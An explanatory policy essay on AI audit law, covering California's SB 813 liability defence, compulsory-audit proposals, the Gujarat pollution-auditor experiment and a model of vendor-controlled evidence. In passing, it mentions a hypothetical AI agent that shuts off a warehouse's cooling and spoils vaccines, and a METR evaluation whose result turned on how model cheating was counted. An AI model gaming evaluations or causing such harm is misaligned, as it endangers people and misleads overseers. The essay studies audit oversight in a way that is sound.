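SB 813 was originally much more generous to developers. In the 2025 version, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The law firm Pillsbury described this protection as an affirmative defence that only intentional misconduct would defeat. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises a version that instead created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care.

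Suppose a certified AI agent runs a warehouse's cooling system, switches it off one night and spoils $3 million of vaccines. The vaccines' owner can prove that the developer had ignored two earlier reports of the same fault. Under the affirmative defence, the developer would probably still win, because ignoring the reports was careless but not intentional. Under the presumption, the owner could win by showing the jury those reports. The owner has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit anyway, so the presumption might have changed little in law. It could have mattered more in the courtroom if a judge had told jurors to start by assuming that the developer was careful.

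The enacted law contains neither form of the defence. Section 8898.4 provides only that an audit performed under a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists this clause among amendments made in July in response to stakeholders. The vaccine owner's jury would hear that the developer had passed an audit and could decide how much weight to give it. The audit could also help the owner if the auditor had warned about the cooling fault. A court would probably have admitted such evidence even without the clause.

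The July version created a commission to write audit standards, but the enacted version has the agency identify existing standards while it decides who qualifies as an IVO. The clause doesn't make clear which of those standards will count as "identified" under the law in a lawsuit. It also doesn't require an IVO to have done the audit.

There are reasonable arguments for the legal defence that the bill offered certified developers. Certification was voluntary, so developers needed a reason to pay for it and let outsiders inspect their work. Without the defence, they would have got an expensive audit and perhaps a document that opponents could use against them in court. Pillsbury argued that the bill would reduce uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation. A certifier could also have demanded changes before a model hurt anyone, while a lawsuit comes after the harm.

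But the injured person would have borne the burden of that incentive. The vaccine owner didn't choose the certifier and couldn't inspect its work. Developers would have had reason to prefer whichever certifier asked the fewest questions. A certificate also doesn't guarantee a safe product, since the defective PIP implants had one, and a certificate issued in March is weak evidence about a model that the developer changed in June.

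The defence would be easier to justify if it covered only the faults a certifier had tested for. If the certifier had cut the agent's power and data a hundred times to check whether the cooling stayed on, the developer could fairly ask a jury to presume that it had been careful about that risk. A certificate for resisting hackers should not help the developer defend itself over the spoiled vaccines.

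### Proposals to make audits compulsory

California's legislature has repeatedly considered requiring AI audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted several bills that either lost an audit requirement before passing or had not yet passed. In a letter on AB 1405, business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. SB 813 and AB 1405 supply part of that framework, though the registry won't be complete until more than three years after SB 53 became law.

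Other proposals would go further. SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The lead auditor would sign the results, and the developer would publish a summary. The committee wrote in July that Governor JB Pritzker had signalled he would sign the bill and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require twice-yearly checks by licensed organisations, with violations referred to the US attorney general.

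Anthropic published its own proposal in June, which would require developers to give a qualified evaluator their most capable models and an unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review and could criticise the company freely if it left out confidential details. METR's reviews of Anthropic already work much like this. The rule would prohibit an approval right like the one OpenAI had in June. It would also have limited Anthropic's choice over whether to show Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the company, though Anthropic might still have been able to leave out the British institute.

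These proposals would still need to specify how much work an auditor must do before signing. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state that, for example, a company followed its safety framework. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that it found no sign that the company failed to follow the framework. METR's conclusion about Sol, which it reached while distrusting its own main measurement, fits neither level.

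The July version of SB 813 would have created two tiers of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for models that substantially exceed it. The enacted version has neither tier, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. Where none exist, one auditor could sign a report in 2029 after three months inside a company and another after a week with its documents. Each report's limitations section should show this difference, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited.

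## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and a model of evidence control

California's registration law limits the ties between AI auditors and their clients, but a company that wants an audit still chooses and pays the auditor. Most audit markets work this way, so there is little evidence on what a different arrangement would change. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator let economists change who chose factories' auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

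### Audits that factories bought

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To keep auditors honest, the court required them to get a new certificate every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. They could lose their certificate for filing a false report.

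These safeguards failed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit that would cost about $800 to do properly at a typical textile factory. Some auditors had probably measured nothing, and Delve's cheap packages raised a similar doubt. The economists sent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

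The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
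3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, to about 5 percent of readings. Far more of the auditors' readings than the colleges' fell just below the limit, which shows that some auditors still skewed their results.

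The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the fall in air and water pollutants at 28 percent. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

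The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had the most reason to cut because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was already willing to act on them.

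### Which change did the work

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because every plant under the new system got all three at once. It does rule out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them.

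The accuracy bonus came a year later, so its effect can be roughly judged on its own. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests the re-checks helped too. Near the end of the study, the colleges re-measured pollution at some plants still under the old system, and auditors who had just had a client re-checked became more accurate at other old-system plants.

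Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without re-checks would let an auditor pocket the extra money. Re-checks without random assignment would leave lenient auditors attractive to the next client. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors too little money to take the measurements.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015 the state has used software to assign auditors at random for a fixed fee, which the factories now pay. The experiment did not test having factories pay the fixed fee, though the source of the money may matter less than whether the factory can choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. The board had also approved on-site re-checks by academic auditors. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later officials themselves were still reviewing the reports instead.

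In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) takes this to mean that companies can still hire their own auditors, which would bring back the conflict of interest in those audits.

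### Why claims about AI are harder to re-check

An engineering college can return to the same chimney, measure the same substance by the same method, and compare the result with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Some claims about AI are nearly as easy to check. Anyone with the bank's hiring records can recalculate the women's impact ratio. But the developer may have replaced the model since the audit, and many claims have no agreed limit or even an agreed method of measurement. For example, METR's main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating.

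The evidence also tends to come from the system under audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales and taking the lowest as the overall grade. The scales cover who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's own AI tools share components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. Most outside auditors of algorithms today work for the company they audit. If a regulator appointed and paid them instead, and they had enforceable access, the first grade would rise to 3. The audit as a whole would still get a 1 if they relied on logs that the developer could edit.

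When one AI checks another, shared components can lead both to miss the same problems. If a guardrail and an AI auditor each miss one leak in five and their mistakes are unrelated, 4 percent of leaks get past both. If both run on the same base model and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12 percent. Paying the auditor from a central fund would not change that correlation.

### A vendor that controls the evidence

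Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of a market in which the vendor controls part of the evidence. They use "proxy compliance" to mean that the vendor meets the visible requirement exactly but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. In the bank's case, the vendor would be the developer of the screening model, and the harm would be unlawful discrimination.

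| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| t | How open the product is to inspection, through logs, documents and test access | The vendor |
| e | The vendor's effort to prevent harm | The vendor |
| m | The customer's monitoring | The customer |
| T | The minimum openness a product needs before anyone buys it | Purchasing or certification rules |
| s | The cost of switching to another vendor | The market and the technology |
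| Δ | Extra exposure from independent audits | The law |
| q | The chance of harm | Falls as e rises |
| p | The chance that usable evidence emerges | Rises with t and m |

The moves come in this order:

1. The vendor chooses t and e.
2. The customer sees both, buys if t is at least T, and then decides how much to monitor.
3. Harm happens or doesn't. If there is usable evidence, the regulator penalises the vendor.

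If the sale goes ahead, the payoffs are:

- Vendor: B − c(t) − c(e) − F × q × (p + Δ)
- Customer: V − I − c(m) − K × q × (1 − d × p ÷ (1 + s))

B is the vendor's gain from the sale, and F is the penalty. V is the product's value to the customer, I is the cost of installing it, and K is what the harm would cost the customer. The customer can recover a share d of K if it has evidence and could easily leave. High switching costs shrink d because the customer can no longer credibly threaten to leave. The function c gives the cost of each kind of effort, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

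The vendor never chooses more openness than T. It has already made the sale, so further openness would only cost money and produce evidence against it.

In a numerical example, F, K and d equal 1, and each cost is half the square of the effort. The chance of harm is 0.6 − e, and the chance of usable evidence, p, is 1 − exp(−t − m). The required openness T is 0.2, and there are no independent audits. If switching is hard (s = 9), the customer can recover only a tenth of what it otherwise would, so it monitors very little (m = 0.03), and p is 0.205.

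The vendor increases its effort until the next unit costs as much as it saves in expected penalties. That unit saves 0.205 directly, plus 0.023 because a customer who faces less harm monitors less. The vendor therefore stops at e = 0.228, which leaves a 37 percent chance of harm. The best level of effort for society would be 0.6, where the chance of harm is zero.

| Case | T | s | Δ | m | e | Chance of harm |
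|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard | 0.2 | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easy | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easy, stricter requirement | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 23% |
| Switching is hard, stricter requirement | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 31% |
| Switching is hard, independent audits | 0.2 | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The first two cases and the level of auditing in the last case come from Burnat and Davidson. The two cases with a stricter requirement use their equations with a higher T.

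A stricter requirement on its own lowers harm from 27 to 23 percent when switching is easy. But if switching also becomes hard, harm rises to 31 percent, even though the vendor is visibly more compliant. This could happen if regulators demand more documents from the developer while the bank builds its whole hiring process around that developer's tools. Harm would barely change if the new documents contained hardly any usable evidence.

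### What audit rights and portability change

In the model, independent audits work however hard it is for the customer to switch vendors, because they don't depend on the customer. When a vendor prevents all harm, its customer has no reason to monitor, so the required openness alone provides a 0.18 chance of evidence. The vendor will prevent all harm only if that chance reaches 0.6, so audits have to add the other 0.42.

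Portability lets a customer move its data, settings and records to another vendor. In the example, it lowers harm from 37 to 27 percent by making monitoring worthwhile. The effect is weaker if the customer can't monitor well or bears little of the harm. When an applicant loses a job because she was rejected, the bank may lose nothing unless she sues, so portability alone might do little for her.

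Factories in Gujarat could easily change auditors, which was part of the problem because they could look for a lenient one. The bank should be able to leave the developer of its screening model. But if it can also drop its bias monitor whenever the alerts become inconvenient, the monitor's seller has a reason to send fewer of them.

### Observed behaviour and assumed behaviour

The experiment measured the behavior of real auditors and factories. It supports the model's assumption that companies prevent harm when they expect a penalty, since the plants facing the harshest penalties cut pollution most. It did not measure the cost of switching AI vendors. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

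The model's percentages are illustrative and not fitted to data. The model has one vendor, which makes its choices once and has no reputation to protect. It also makes a more doubtful assumption, that the customer can see how much the vendor does to prevent harm but considers only openness when deciding whether to buy. If customers paid more for safer products, the vendor would have a reason to prevent harm even without penalties.

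The model also assumes that independent audits produce real evidence. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that captured or ceremonial audits would contribute little to Δ. Gujarat's old audits were like this, and the experiment shows one way to make them informative.

### Competition and expertise

A company that chooses its auditor can pick one who knows its technology, and auditors who compete for clients have a reason to improve. A random draw might send the bank's hiring model to someone who has only tested chatbots. The shortage of experts makes this problem worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding specialists with conflicts of interest could leave too few qualified auditors, although it calls for safeguards if those specialists take part.

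A second experiment with the same regulator showed that inspecting plants at random can be wasteful. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) estimated that inspections at plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of inspections at randomly chosen plants.

Central assignment has been slow to spread in finance too. In 2010 Congress told the US securities regulator, the SEC, to study how to assign credit-rating agencies to complex securities, so that issuers could not pick their own. The SEC was then to set up a system as it saw fit. According to the law firm Orrick, its December 2012 report weighed three options and recommended a roundtable.

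The loss of competition matters less if auditors were competing to be cheap and lenient, as in Gujarat. A regulator can also keep much of the expertise by drawing only from auditors qualified for the product. It can appoint them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for work where an auditor must first learn the client's business. In Gujarat, more auditors applied than the experiment could use. The result on inspections concerns which plants to visit, so a regulator could choose the riskiest companies itself and still assign their auditors at random.

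New York could try the Gujarat design with its bias audits, since many firms can calculate an impact ratio and a second firm can repeat the calculation from the same records. For frontier models, choosing at random among two or three qualified evaluators would change little. A regulator could instead fix the evaluator's fee and access for several years and have another evaluator repeat some of the tests. The developer would also have to lose the right to replace an evaluator after a bad result, or the evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer.
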